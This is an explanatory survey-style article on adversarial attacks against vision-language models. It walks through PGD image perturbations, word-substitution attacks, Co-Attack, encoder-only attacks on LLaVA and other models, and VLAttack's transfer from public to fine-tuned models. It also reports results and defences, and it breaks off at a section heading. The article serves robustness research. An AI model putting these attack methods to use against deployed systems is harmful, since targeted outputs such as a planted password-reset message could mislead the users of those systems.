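# Adversarial attacks on vision-language models: VLAttack, the evaluation of large vision-language models, and what each attack assumes the attacker knows

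## Vision-language models, adversarial examples and what an attacker may know

A vision-language model is a neural network that handles images and text together. It can find the photograph that fits a caption, describe a picture or answer a question about it. Like earlier image classifiers, these models make mistakes after small, deliberate changes to their input, often changes that a person looking at the image would not notice. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the model that the attacker wants to fool is called the victim.

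Much of the research concerns attackers who cannot see inside the target model. Yin, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *VLATTACK*, used a public model to attack private models that others had fine-tuned from it. Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, attacked models that answer in free text, using general-purpose public encoders to compute the altered images. Both papers use the term "black-box", but an attacker who starts from the model the target was fine-tuned from is in a much better position than one who starts from a general-purpose encoder. A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of attacker achieved it.

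### From pixels and words to embeddings

The model converts an image or a sentence into an embedding, a list of a few hundred numbers that represents its content. For text, a tokenizer first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and each token becomes a vector. A transformer then turns these vectors into one vector for the whole sentence, using layers that update each token's vector with information from the others. A vision transformer processes an image in nearly the same way, using square patches instead of words. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, split into patches 16 pixels wide, gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches.

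Later attacks rely on CLIP more than on any other model. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each followed by a linear projection into a shared space. The model compares an image embedding *u* with a text embedding *v* by their cosine similarity, *u*·*v* / (|*u*||*v*|), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

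Training raised this number for real pairs and lowered it for false ones. Each batch held 32,768 real pairs, so only 32,768 of the about 1.07 billion possible image-text combinations were correct. After enough training, a photograph of a dog lies close to the sentence "a photo of a dog" and far from most others.

An attacker can exploit the same arrangement. The similarity score is differentiable with respect to the pixels, so anyone who has the encoders can calculate how to change each pixel to increase the image's similarity to a sentence that does not describe it.

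### Four designs

CLIP encodes the image and the sentence separately and compares them only in the final similarity score. In *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022) call this an aligned model. They contrast it with a fused model, which has an additional encoder that processes both inputs together.

*Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced ALBEF, a fused model with a 12-layer vision transformer, a six-layer text encoder and a six-layer joint encoder. The joint encoder uses cross-attention, in which the vectors for the words take in information from the vectors for the image patches at each layer. TCL, another model that Zhang and colleagues attacked, has the same three parts. *ViLT* (Kim, Son and Kim, 2021) introduced a model without a separate image encoder. One linear operation turns each patch into a vector,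 and a single transformer processes patches and words together from the start. This design made ViLT up to tens of times faster than earlier models.

BLIP has a vision transformer whose output enters a joint encoder through cross-attention. Yin and colleagues classify ViLT and BLIP as "encoder-only" because in both, a small output layer on top of the encoder gives the answer.

Encoder-decoder models such as OFA and UniTAB have no such layer for each task. An encoder reads the image and text, and a decoder generates the answer one token at a time until it produces an end marker. The vocabulary includes tokens for positions in the image, so four tokens can describe a box around an object. One network can therefore caption images, answer questions and locate objects without changing its structure.

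A large vision-language model joins an image encoder to a large language model. A projector between them converts image embeddings into vectors that the language model can take as input alongside the user's words. The survey by Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025), *When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals*, lists the components of the models most often attacked. LLaVA has a ViT-L/14 vision transformer, a linear projector and the language model Vicuna. MiniGPT-4 also uses a linear projector and Vicuna, but its vision transformer is larger. The image encoders and projectors of GPT-4V and Gemini are not public. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, BLIP had 224 million parameters and MiniGPT-4 had 14.1 billion. Most of that difference is in the language model, but according to Dai and colleagues, most attacks on large vision-language models target the encoder or the projector.

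### Pre-training, fine-tuning and tasks

Developers usually train the smaller models in two stages. Pre-training teaches general skills from a very large collection of image-text pairs. ALBEF, for example, learned to give matching images and texts similar embeddings, to predict the 15 per cent of caption tokens that were hidden, and to judge whether a caption belonged to an image. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller labelled dataset for one task, and it normally changes all the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. In an encoder-only model, it also adds a new output layer. A company can therefore download a public model, fine-tune it on its own data and keep the result private. With a large vision-language model, the user more often states the task in the prompt.

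Six tasks recur in the attack literature.

| Task | Input | Output | Common test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-text retrieval | An image or a caption | The best match from a collection | Flickr30K, MSCOCO |
| Visual question answering | An image and a question | An answer | VQAv2 |
| Visual entailment | An image and a statement | Entailment, neutral or contradiction | SNLI-VE |
| Visual reasoning | Two images and a statement | Whether the statement is true of them | NLVR2 |
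| Referring expression comprehension | An image and a phrase such as "green shirt" | A box around the object | RefCOCO and its variants |
| Captioning | An image | A sentence | MSCOCO |

Models can perform the same task in different ways. For retrieval, CLIP ranks candidates only by the similarity of the image and text embeddings. ALBEF makes a shortlist that way and then ranks it with its joint encoder, so an attacker has two stages to disrupt. For question answering, ViLT picks from a fixed list of answers. Li and colleagues gave ALBEF a decoder for this task but limited it to 3,192 possible answers, while LLaVA can answer in free text. It is easy to check whether an attack has changed an answer chosen from a fixed list. Free text is harder to check because a reply may be partly wrong or give the right answer in different words.

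### A small change, in numbers

The standard definition of an adversarial example comes from image classification. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) takes a natural input *x*, a distance measure *D* and a small number ε, and defines an altered input *x′* as a valid adversarial example if *D*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε and the model gets *x′* wrong. Most papers also require that the model got *x* right, since an attack achieves nothing if the model was already wrong.

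For images, the usual distance is the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm), and ε is the perturbation budget. Papers write the budget as a fraction of 255 because pixel values run from 0 to 255. Under a budget of 8/255, a pixel value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, a change of up to about 3 per cent of the full range in either direction. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 values, and the attacker can change each one independently. If each value can take 17 whole numbers, the number of permitted images has about 185,000 digits.

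This is why a limit that looks strict still allows a large change in the model's output. Suppose that raising any one value by one unit shifts the model's score for the right answer by 0.0001, up for some values and down for others. An attacker who moves all 150,528 values by 8 units, each in the direction that lowers the score, lowers it by about 120. Real networks are not linear, so this sum is only a rough guide, but small changes still add up.

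Perturbation budgets differ between papers. Zhang and colleagues allowed 2/255, which keeps a pixel value of 120 between 118 and 122. Zhao and colleagues allowed 8/255. Yin and colleagues allowed 16/255 on most tasks, a range of 104 to 136, but only 4/255 on referring expressions, because a slight shift in one coordinate can make a predicted box wrong and the tighter budget showed the differences between methods better. Success rates measured at 16/255 and 2/255 are not directly comparable, because the larger budget lets the attacker change the image more.

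Yin and colleagues let the attacker replace one word of the text, and Zhang and colleagues one token. Yin and colleagues also required the new sentence to have a similarity of at least 0.95 to the original, as measured by a separate sentence encoder. Even one word is a sizeable part of a question in VQAv2, where the average question is only about six tokens long.

The pixel limit is a convention that real attackers need not follow. Carlini and colleagues call such limits a poor match for real threats but still defend their use. They argue that the limits are precise enough to test against, and that a model that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under the looser conditions of the real world.

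### Projected gradient descent

Nearly every image attack in this literature uses projected gradient descent (PGD) or a close relative. The attacker first chooses a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly, and then repeats a short routine:

1. Run the model on the current image and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives for each pixel value the direction of change that would raise the loss.
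3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step in that direction.
4. Put back inside the budget any value that has left it. This is the "projection".

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update as

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π( *x*ₜ + α · sgn(∇ₓ L(θ, *x*ₜ, *y*)) )

where *L* is the loss, θ the weights, *y* the right answer, α the step size, sgn the sign (+1 or −1) of each entry of the gradient, and Π the projection. Take the pixel of 120 again, with a step of 2 and a budget of 8. If the gradient points upwards five times running, the value goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The fifth step would take it to 130, and the projection returns it to 128. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one step of the full size ε and stops.

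PGD might get stuck at a poor local maximum of the loss, so Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This is fair evidence that an ordinary run raises the loss about as much as a gradient-based attack can. However, the evidence comes from small classifiers of handwritten digits and tiny photographs, and vision-language models are far bigger.

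The loss can be almost any function of the image. Retrieval doesn't predict a class label, so Zhang and colleagues used a loss that grows as the altered image's embedding moves away from the original's. Zhao and colleagues chose a particular false answer and took 100 steps to pull the image's embedding towards the embedding of that answer, or of a picture generated from it.

Step 2 needs the weights of some model. An attacker who lacks the victim's weights can run PGD on a surrogate, a model whose weights the attacker has, and rely on the altered image fooling the victim as well. If it does, the attack is said to transfer. The attacker can instead estimate the gradient by sending the victim many slightly different images and observing how its answers change.

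### Replacing words

PGD does not carry over to text because a word cannot be changed by a small amount. For text, attacks on vision-language models mostly borrow a method from *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020), which uses the language model BERT to find substitute words.

The method first masks each word in turn and ranks the words by how far the victim model's score for the right answer falls. BERT then proposes likely replacements for the top-ranked words. The original word stays in BERT's input at this step, because if "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well but change the meaning. The attack tries the replacements one at a time and stops if one changes the victim's answer. If none does, it keeps the replacement that lowers the right answer's score most and moves on to the next word.

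This attack cut a fine-tuned BERT classifier's accuracy on IMDB film reviews from 90.9 per cent to 11.4 per cent while changing 4.4 per cent of the words. It needed an average of 454 queries to the victim model per review, and its ranking step uses the model's numerical scores, which many services do not reveal. An attacker who has access to an encoder can avoid needing those scores. Zhang and colleagues chose the replacement that moved the embedding furthest from the original, so they did not need scores from the downstream task.

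Yin and colleagues give an example in which replacing "kid" with "child" in a question about a picture did not change the victim model's answer, but replacing "small" with "cute" did. The second swap arguably changes the question's meaning too. This is a persistent problem with text attacks, because a new answer may not be a mistake if the question has changed.

### Threat models

A threat model describes the conditions of an attack. Zhao and colleagues divide it into the attacker's knowledge, goal and capability, adapting the scheme of Carlini and colleagues to models that generate text.

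An untargeted attacker wants any wrong caption or answer, while a targeted attacker wants a specific one chosen in advance, such as a description of a photographed armchair as a drawing of a sports car. The two attacks differ only slightly in PGD, where the untargeted attacker raises the loss on the right answer and the targeted attacker lowers the loss on the chosen one. Targeted attacks are much harder, because far fewer outputs count as a success.

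Capability covers both the perturbation budget and which inputs the attacker can change. Zhao and colleagues forbid any change to the user's text, whereas Yin and colleagues allow changes to both the image and the question. An attack success rate, the share of tested inputs on which the attack meets the paper's own criterion, depends on all of these choices.

Defenders measure worst-case behaviour because random testing can easily miss a rare failure that an attacker would deliberately look for. Carlini and colleagues point out that a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in a million random tests. If a strong attacker tries hard and cannot make the system fail, random inputs are unlikely to do so either.

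### What the attacker knows

Papers describe the attacker's knowledge more loosely than any other part of the threat model. They usually call an attack white-box if the attacker has the victim model's weights and can compute its gradients, and black-box if not. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also lists grey-box and no-box attacks. In a no-box attack, the attacker has no knowledge of the model and no direct access to it.

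These labels leave out much of what an attacker may know. *Wild Patterns* (2017) objects that even attackers who claim zero knowledge effectively know something about the training data. Two computer-security surveys of the type called SoK ("systematization of knowledge") go further. *SoK* (2024) finds that older frameworks do not properly cover the attacker's information, a gap that mattered little when most attacks were white-box. In the other *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) reviewed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by queries, by the content of the replies and by the data available to the attacker. Vision-language models need a somewhat different list, because the model under attack is often related to a public one and its users type questions.

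- Does the attacker have the victim's weights? If so, PGD can run on the victim itself. Attacks of this sort give the most accurate measure of robustness, and Carlini and colleagues note that a model which withstands them also withstands black-box attackers, while the reverse does not follow.
- Does the attacker know the architecture? Yin and colleagues assume that the victim has the same structure as the public model, or most of it. For a large vision-language model, the useful fact is which image encoder it contains. If that encoder is public and its weights have not changed since, the attacker has white-box access to a part of a victim that is otherwise closed.
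- Is there a public pre-trained version of the victim? This differs from having the weights, since fine-tuning has altered them, and it also differs from having just any surrogate. Suya and colleagues treat public models as a resource in their own right: whoever downloads a model trained on data like the victim's benefits from that data without ever seeing it.
- Does the attacker know the task? A loss built on the final answer requires the possible answers. A loss built on the model's internal features does not, so the attacker can compute the perturbation without knowing what the victim has learned to do.
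- Does the attacker know what the user will ask? Someone who puts an altered image on a web page has no control over the questions that people put to a model about it. In their main measurements Zhao and colleagues used one fixed question, "what is the content of this image?" *An Image Is Worth 1000 Lies* (2024) treats the transfer of an altered image from one prompt to another as a problem of its own.
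- How many of the victim's answers may the attacker see beforehand, and what do they contain? An attack that sees none is a pure transfer attack, and one that makes use of them is query-assisted. Trying several candidates on the victim and keeping the one that works counts as query-assisted, even if the attacker computed every candidate on a surrogate.

Suya and colleagues distinguish answers that give a label alone, confidence scores for the few most likely labels, or scores for every label. A chatbot's reply fits none of these categories well because it is only text. An attacker can still turn the reply into a score by measuring how close its embedding is to that of the desired answer, as Zhao and colleagues did.

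More information does not always improve an attack in practice. Suya and colleagues built an attack that used the top label's confidence score. It beat the previous best method for that setting but mostly lost to an existing attack that used only the label. They suspect that methods using the top label's score are immature. They also gave surrogate models to an older query-based attack that a newer paper had reported outperforming. With this extra knowledge, the older attack was no longer worse than the newer one.

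## Experiments with full access to the model

White-box experiments are meant to measure how badly a model can fail within a given perturbation budget, which would be the most damage any attacker could do under the same limits. But researchers can only measure what a particular attack achieves, and a weak attack makes the model look safer than it is. Some published numbers differ mostly for this reason.

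### Image, text or both

In 2022 Zhang and colleagues carried out what they believed was the first systematic study of attacks on vision-language pre-trained models. They attacked ALBEF, TCL and two versions of CLIP to find out which input an attacker should change and which part of the model to target.

Retrieval has no fixed set of labels, so the attack has to target the embeddings that determine the ranking. For images, PGD maximised the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the embeddings of the altered and original images.

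An attack can target the embedding from any of ALBEF's three encoders. Each embedding contains a vector for every patch or word, plus one for the class token, an extra token whose vector summarizes the whole input. An attack can target the class token alone or the full embedding. With three choices of input (image, text or both), this makes twelve attacks. The table gives their success rates on image-to-text retrieval with Flickr30K, counting only the top-ranked caption. The image budget was 2/255, with ten PGD steps, and the text budget was one replaced token.

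| Embedding attacked | Text changed | Image changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate encoders, class token | 10.1% | 48.7% | 64.8% |
| Separate encoders, full embedding | 7.3% | 59.2% | 66.4% |
| Joint encoder, class token | 13.7% | 20.5% | 35.9% |
| Joint encoder, full embedding | 7.7% | 60.0% | 65.7% |

Changing both inputs worked best in every row. Changing the image mattered far more than changing the text, but the comparison is uneven because the image attack can adjust every pixel value, while the text attack swaps one token. The choice of target also made a large difference. When only the image was changed, attacking the joint encoder's class token succeeded a third as often as attacking its full embedding. Testing only the class token would have made ALBEF look much more robust than it is.

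These rates also depend on how strictly success is defined. For the attack in the top row with both inputs changed, the success rate fell from 64.8 to 43.2 per cent when the right caption had to drop out of the ten highest-ranked captions, so for some images it had dropped only a few places.

Results differed on other tasks. In visual entailment, ALBEF's classifier reads only the joint embedding, and attacking that full embedding succeeded on 52.7 per cent of pairs, compared with 39.5 per cent for the separate embeddings. In retrieval, attacks on the two targets were about equally successful, probably because ALBEF uses the separate embeddings to make its shortlist. Text also mattered more in entailment. When the attack targeted the separate class tokens, replacing one token in the statement succeeded slightly more often (26.7 per cent) than altering the image (25.5 per cent). On referring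 expressions, no attack in the grid had a success rate above 22.4 per cent.

### When two attacks cancel out

Changing both the image and the text doesn't always help. In an entailment example from Zhang and colleagues, altering only the image changed ALBEF's answer from "entailment" to "contradiction". When they also altered the text, computing each change independently, the attack failed.

This happens because each change moves the joint embedding in a particular direction. If each change alone would move it by a distance *d*, and the angle between their directions is β, together they move it by 2*d* · cos(β/2). At 60 degrees that is about 1.7*d*. At 120 degrees it is exactly *d*, so adding the second change gains nothing, and at larger angles the pair moves the embedding less than either change would alone. On the entailment data, the angles between separately computed changes were spread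 from 0 to 180 degrees.

Co-Attack, the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed, coordinates the two. It changes the text first, because optimising over words is hard, and then computes the image change with the new text already in place. Write *x* and *t* for the original image and text, *x*′ and *t*′ for the altered ones, *E* for an encoder and *L* for the divergence between two embeddings. For a fused model the image attack maximises

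*L*( *E*ⱼₒᵢₙₜ(*x*′, *t*′), *E*ⱼₒᵢₙₜ(*x*, *t*′) ) + α · *L*( *E*ⱼₒᵢₙₜ(*x*′, *t*′), *E*ⱼₒᵢₙₜ(*x*, *t*) )

The left-hand term rewards an image change that moves the joint embedding away from its position after the text change. The term with α rewards distance from the embedding of the original pair, which rules out an image change that undoes the effect of the text. With this objective, most of the angles fell below 90 degrees.

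For an aligned model such as CLIP, which has no joint embedding, Co-Attack maximises

*L*( *E*ᵢₘₐ𝓰ₑ(*x*′), *E*ᵢₘₐ𝓰ₑ(*x*) ) + α · *L*( *E*ᵢₘₐ𝓰ₑ(*x*′), *E*ₜₑₓₜ(*t*′) )

so that the altered image moves away both from its old position and from the altered text. The authors set α to 3 in both cases, but any value from 1 to 5 gave similar results.

On Flickr30K, coordinating the attacks raised the success rate from 64.0 to 73.8 per cent against CLIP and from 65.7 to 70.6 per cent against ALBEF. Against ALBEF on the larger MSCOCO collection, Co-Attack did slightly worse than the separate attacks, at 58.8 per cent compared with 60.5.

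The entailment results are the best evidence that image and text changes often cancel each other out. All the attacks here used the classifier's output scores, unlike those in the earlier grid. Against ALBEF, an existing PGD attack on the image alone succeeded on 77.3 per cent of pairs, separate attacks on both image and text on 70.6 per cent, and Co-Attack on 79.3 per cent. Adding uncoordinated text changes thus lowered the success rate by about seven points, while coordinated changes raised it by only two. The three attacks ranked in the same order against TCL. Co-Attack later became a standard baseline, including for VLAttack.

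### Large models and single-step pixel changes

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) attacked OpenFlamingo-9B, a model that answers in free text. It connects a CLIP image encoder to a seven-billion-parameter language model through cross-attention. In their scenario, an honest user shows the model a picture that someone else has tampered with.

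A caption has no single label either, but the model does assign a probability to each token. The untargeted attack therefore takes a human-written caption *y* and maximises its negative log-likelihood,

−Σₗ log *p*( *y*ₗ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₗ₋₁, image, prompt )

which makes every token of the right caption less likely. The targeted attack minimises the same sum for a sentence that the attacker has chosen. In both cases the gradient has to pass back through the whole language model before it reaches the pixels. Schlarmann and Hein used APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with 500 steps on each of 1,000 images per dataset.

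The experiments used CIDEr to score captions. CIDEr counts the word sequences that a caption shares with human-written captions and gives rarer sequences more weight. Zero is the worst score and good models exceed 100. Human captions shuffled at random between images score about 3.

A perturbation budget of 1/255 cut OpenFlamingo's caption score on COCO images from 84.0 to 9.6. Accuracy on OK-VQA, which contains questions that need outside knowledge, fell from 34.7 to 1.9 per cent. At 4/255, the caption score was 1.7, lower than the score for the shuffled captions.

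The targeted attack had to make the model produce an exact sentence. At 1/255, "Please reset your password" appeared in the output for 51.7 per cent of images. OpenFlamingo can also take a few captioned example images before the one it has to describe. When the attacker could alter those too, the rate rose to 86 per cent. A longer sentence about side effects after vaccination worked for 4 per cent of images at 1/255 without examples, but for 83.8 per cent at 4/255.

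Targeted attacks also need many steps. In a test on 100 images at 1/255, ten steps were enough to lower the caption score to 38.6, but no targeted attack had succeeded by then. Stopping there could have made the model appear to resist targeted attacks, but their success rate rose to 12 per cent after 100 steps, 56 per cent after 500 and 83 per cent after 5,000.

### Weak and strong attacks on the same models

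*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) found the same problem with untargeted attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B. It compared two white-box attacks on 500 images per dataset. One ran APGD for 100 steps against a single correct answer or caption, in half precision to save memory. The other, an ensemble attack, used several correct answers in turn, then retried any images on which these attacks had failed in single precision.

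| Test | No attack | APGD, 4/255 | APGD, 8/255 | Ensemble, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (accuracy) | 75.5% | 28.4% | 26.3% | 0% |
| TextVQA (accuracy) | 42.9% | 6.2% | 6.5% | 0% |
| COCO captions (CIDEr) | 121.3 | 12.9 | 6.3 | 1.6 |

On VQAv2, LLaVA still answered 26.3 per cent of questions correctly under the single-answer attack and none under the ensemble attack. One likely reason is that datasets like VQAv2 accept several answers to a question. An attack that makes "sofa" unlikely may push the model to "couch", which still counts as correct. The 26.3 per cent therefore reflects a weakness in the single-answer attack, and LLaVA has no robustness at this budget.

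In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) ran untargeted PGD on 500 VQAv2 questions. At a budget of 8/255, accuracy fell from 87.4 to 79.0 per cent for LLaVA-1.5-13B and from 42.8 to 33.0 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision. At larger budgets, LLaVA lost much more accuracy than Llama. They suggest that Llama's cross-attention design and larger training set may make it more robust.

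The data do not support that comparison well. Llama answered fewer than half the questions correctly before any attack, although Meta reports 75.2 per cent on this dataset. Fox and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to details of their set-up, such as the prompt format. The attack also ran for few steps, from five at the smallest budget to 30 at the largest.

Llama's accuracy rose from 33.0 per cent at 8/255 to 36.2 per cent at 16/255. Every image allowed at 8/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so a search that came close to the worst case could produce this rise only by chance. At 255/255 the attacker can replace the picture with any other, yet LLaVA still scored 51.4 per cent. Some of those correct answers will have been lucky guesses from the question, and the scoring was generous, since an answer counted as correct if it contained an accepted one. But the attack was probably far from the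 worst case. An attack on LLaVA-1.5-13B's image encoder alone, described below, halved the model's accuracy on the same dataset at 4/255.

### Attacks without the user's question

All these attacks on large models assume that the attacker knows the prompt. *QAVA* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption but still assumes access to the model's weights. It mainly targets InstructBLIP, in which a small transformer called a Q-Former sits between the image encoder and the language model. The Q-Former reads the user's question and condenses the image into 32 vectors relevant to that question.

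QAVA (query-agnostic visual attack) draws questions at random from the 214,354 in the VQAv2 validation set, without checking whether they fit the picture. It runs each question through the Q-Former with the original image and with the altered one, then uses PGD to maximise the squared difference between the two resulting sets of 32 vectors. This optimisation does not use the language model. The test covered 32 images with 50 real questions each, using 20 steps at 8/255.

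| Attack on InstructBLIP | Accuracy afterwards | Time | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | – | – |
| Whole model, one of the real questions | 57.1% | 208 s | 32.6 GB |
| Whole model, all 50 real questions | 42.4% | 7,788 s | 32.6 GB |
| QAVA, ten random questions | 44.9% | 387 s | 6.3 GB |

An attack using ten irrelevant questions lowered accuracy nearly as much as one using all 50 real questions, and took about a twentieth of the time. Even a single random question lowered accuracy to 45.7 per cent. Random questions were much less effective when the attack went through the whole language model, where accuracy was still 54.5 per cent with 25 of them. QAVA also harmed captioning, cutting InstructBLIP's CIDEr score from 160.5 to 16.9.

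The authors say they can't yet explain why irrelevant questions work. Perhaps much of what the Q-Former extracts is the same whatever the question, so an attack that corrupts it for one question also corrupts it for most others. The sample of 32 images is small, but results on the VizWiz dataset were similar, with accuracy falling from 33.1 to 10.7 per cent with random questions and to 10.5 per cent with the real one. The damage also varied by question type. InstructBLIP still scored 73.8 per cent on yes/no questions, but its score on questions with other non-numerical answers fell from 67.0 to 22.1 per cent.

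### Attacking only the image encoder

An attacker who targets only the image encoder does not need the question. Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this in *VEAttack* with the CLIP encoder inside LLaVA. They call their setting "grey-box" because the attacker has full access to the encoder but none to the projector or the language model.

The attack uses PGD to minimize the cosine similarity between the patch vectors of the altered image and those of the original. Targeting the patch vectors matters because LLaVA passes them to the language model and does not use the class token. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, attacking the patch vectors cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's caption score on COCO from 115.5 to 7.1, while attacking the class token cut it to 25.5.

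Mei and colleagues also prove that a linear projector cannot cancel the change an attack makes to the encoder's output, provided the smallest singular value σ of the projector's weight matrix is above zero. A change of size Δ in that output changes the language model's input by at least σΔ. The proof doesn't guarantee that the model's answer will change, and it doesn't cover projectors with several layers.

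The encoder attack was faster than attacks on the whole of LLaVA and did surprisingly well. Mei and colleagues report that it took 8.5 hours on the full COCO test, while single-answer APGD took 25.5 hours and left a higher caption score of 13.1. The ensemble attack took 41.9 hours and lowered the score to 3.1. The encoder attack was less effective on question answering. On TextVQA it left 10.1 per cent of answers correct, where the ensemble attack left none, and on VQAv2 it reduced the accuracy of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA from 75.6 to 37.6 per cent. A model can guess some answers from the question alone, and an attack that does not use the answer cannot prevent this.

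Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, applied the idea of attacking only the image encoder to four newer open models: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, FastVLM-7B and Phi-3.5-Vision. The encoder holds between 1.6 and 18 per cent of these models' parameters, so leaving out the rest saves a lot of memory and time. In the two models they measured, memory use on an 80 GB graphics card fell from 44–47 per cent of capacity to 13–16 per cent. An encoder attack on Qwen took about 100 seconds, while an attack on the full model ran for more than 20 minutes without success.

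The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and 50 steps per attack. The targeted attack paired each photograph with another at random and pulled its embedding towards its partner's. A small language model then judged whether the victim's one-sentence description matched the target or, for the untargeted attack, differed from the original description. The results below are for a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255.

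| Model | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 99.8% | 41.2% |
| FastVLM-7B | 99.8% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.7% | 9.2% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 93.0% | 2.0% |

The untargeted success rates leave little doubt that the encoders are fragile, though the judge may have counted some harmless rewordings as successes. Zini and colleagues' description of Phi as highly robust to targeted attacks is less certain. The attack may have been a poor fit for Phi's encoder, since quadrupling the budget slightly lowered the success rate, to 1.6 per cent. Only a stronger attack, perhaps one through the whole model, could show whether Phi is robust or the attack was poorly suited to it.

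### Defences and private weights

White-box attacks are most useful for testing defences, provided the attacker also knows about the defence. Malik and colleagues tried adding random noise to every image before LLaVA processed it. Accuracy under the ensemble attack rose from near zero to about the level of models with specially trained robust encoders. The noise brought the altered images' features closer to those of the originals, raising their cosine similarity from 0.53 to 0.71. The defence still worked against an attacker who expected noise and averaged the loss over many noisy copies, but Malik and colleagues say that it does not extend to a fully white-box attacker who adapts to it. They also retested an earlier proposal to warn the model in the prompt that the image may have been altered. The warning had seemed to help against single-answer APGD, but it helped only marginally against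 the ensemble attack.

The defence in *PDA* (2026) paraphrases the user's question and breaks it into parts, with some randomness each time. It improved LLaVA's accuracy under PGD at budgets from 2/255 to 8/255. But ordinary PGD computes its gradient for one sampled version of the question, and the defence then samples others, so *PDA* also tests attacks aimed at the random steps. Failed attacks can't establish that a defence is robust, because one that nobody has tried yet might succeed, and a single success is enough to refute the claim.

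White-box results are a poor guide to the risk for a model whose weights are private. The images that Zhang, Xie and colleagues computed on versions of InstructBLIP lowered LLaVA's accuracy only from 78.3 per cent to between 63.9 and 68.8 per cent, even with techniques meant to help them transfer. Mei and colleagues computed images on CLIP's encoder at 8/255, which cut the caption score of LLaVA, which contains that encoder, to 3.7. At twice that budget, 16/255, the same method lowered MiniGPT-4's score from 96.7 to 55.2 and Qwen-VL's only from 138.5 to 131.2; both models use other encoders. A model with secret weights may therefore be nearly as exposed as an open one if it is built on an unmodified public encoder, but much harder to attack if it has its own.

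## VLAttack: attacking fine-tuned models through their public version

Fine-tuning normally changes all of a model's weights, so an attacker who downloads the public model from which a private one was fine-tuned has no exact copy of any part of the private model. VLAttack, which Yin and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2023, is designed for this situation. The attacker uses the public model to compute changes to an image, then uses those changes against the private model. Yin and colleagues believed they were the first to study whether attacks on vision-language models carry over from public models to their fine-tuned versions.

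VLAttack has three stages and stops as soon as an attempt succeeds. It first alters the image. If the victim model still answers correctly, it goes back to the original image and tries replacing a word of the text. If that fails too, it alters both together.

### The image stage

The attacker would need the victim's output layer to attack its final answer directly, and the public model may not have that layer. VLAttack therefore targets the features inside the model. An altered image that produces very different features in the public model will probably do the same in a model fine-tuned from it, which may change the answer.

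Write *x* and *t* for the original image and text, and *x*′ for the altered image. The image encoder consists of a series of blocks, and so does the transformer encoder that reads image and text together. Yin and colleagues define the loss as

*L* = Σᵢ Σⱼ cos( *A*ᵢⱼ(*x*), *A*ᵢⱼ(*x*′) ) + Σₖ Σₘ cos( *B*ₖₘ(*x*, *t*), *B*ₖₘ(*x*′, *t*) )

Here *A*ᵢⱼ is the vector for patch *j* after block *i* of the image encoder, and *B*ₖₘ is the vector for image token *m* after block *k* of the transformer encoder. Each cosine compares a vector from the original image with the same vector from the altered one, and equals 1 if nothing has changed. An image encoder with 12 blocks and 196 patches contributes 2,352 cosines to the sum, each starting at 1. PGD changes the pixels to make the sum as small as possible.

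Yin and colleagues call this the block-wise similarity attack. It covers every block because fine-tuning can change the encoder's final output a lot, and an attack on that output alone might then fail. The loss depends on the question as well as the image, because the transformer encoder reads both. It doesn't use the answer, so the same procedure works for question answering, captioning and locating objects.

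This stage takes 20 steps of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5/255 each. A pixel value that keeps moving in one direction reaches the usual budget of 16/255 in seven steps. The attacker then sends the altered image and the original question to the victim model, and alters the text only if the model still answers correctly.

### The text stage

The texts in these tasks are very short. A phrase in RefCOCO averages 3.57 words, and some of the words carry little meaning. Yin and colleagues therefore saw no need for a new text attack and used BERT-ATTACK, which proposes substitute words with a language model. Each candidate text differs from the original by one word, and VLAttack discards it if its sentence similarity to the original is below 0.95. VLAttack then pairs each remaining candidate with the unaltered image and queries the victim model. If none changes the answer, it keeps them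 all for the last stage.

It is unclear how much the attacker needs to know about the victim model at this stage. BERT-ATTACK, as Li and colleagues designed it, needs the victim's numerical scores to rank the words and their replacements. However, Yin and colleagues' published algorithm for VLAttack only checks whether the answer has changed. When only one word of a six-word question may be changed, an attacker could also skip the ranking and try every word in turn. The text stage could therefore probably work on a service that returns only an answer, but it would take more queries.

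### The cross-search

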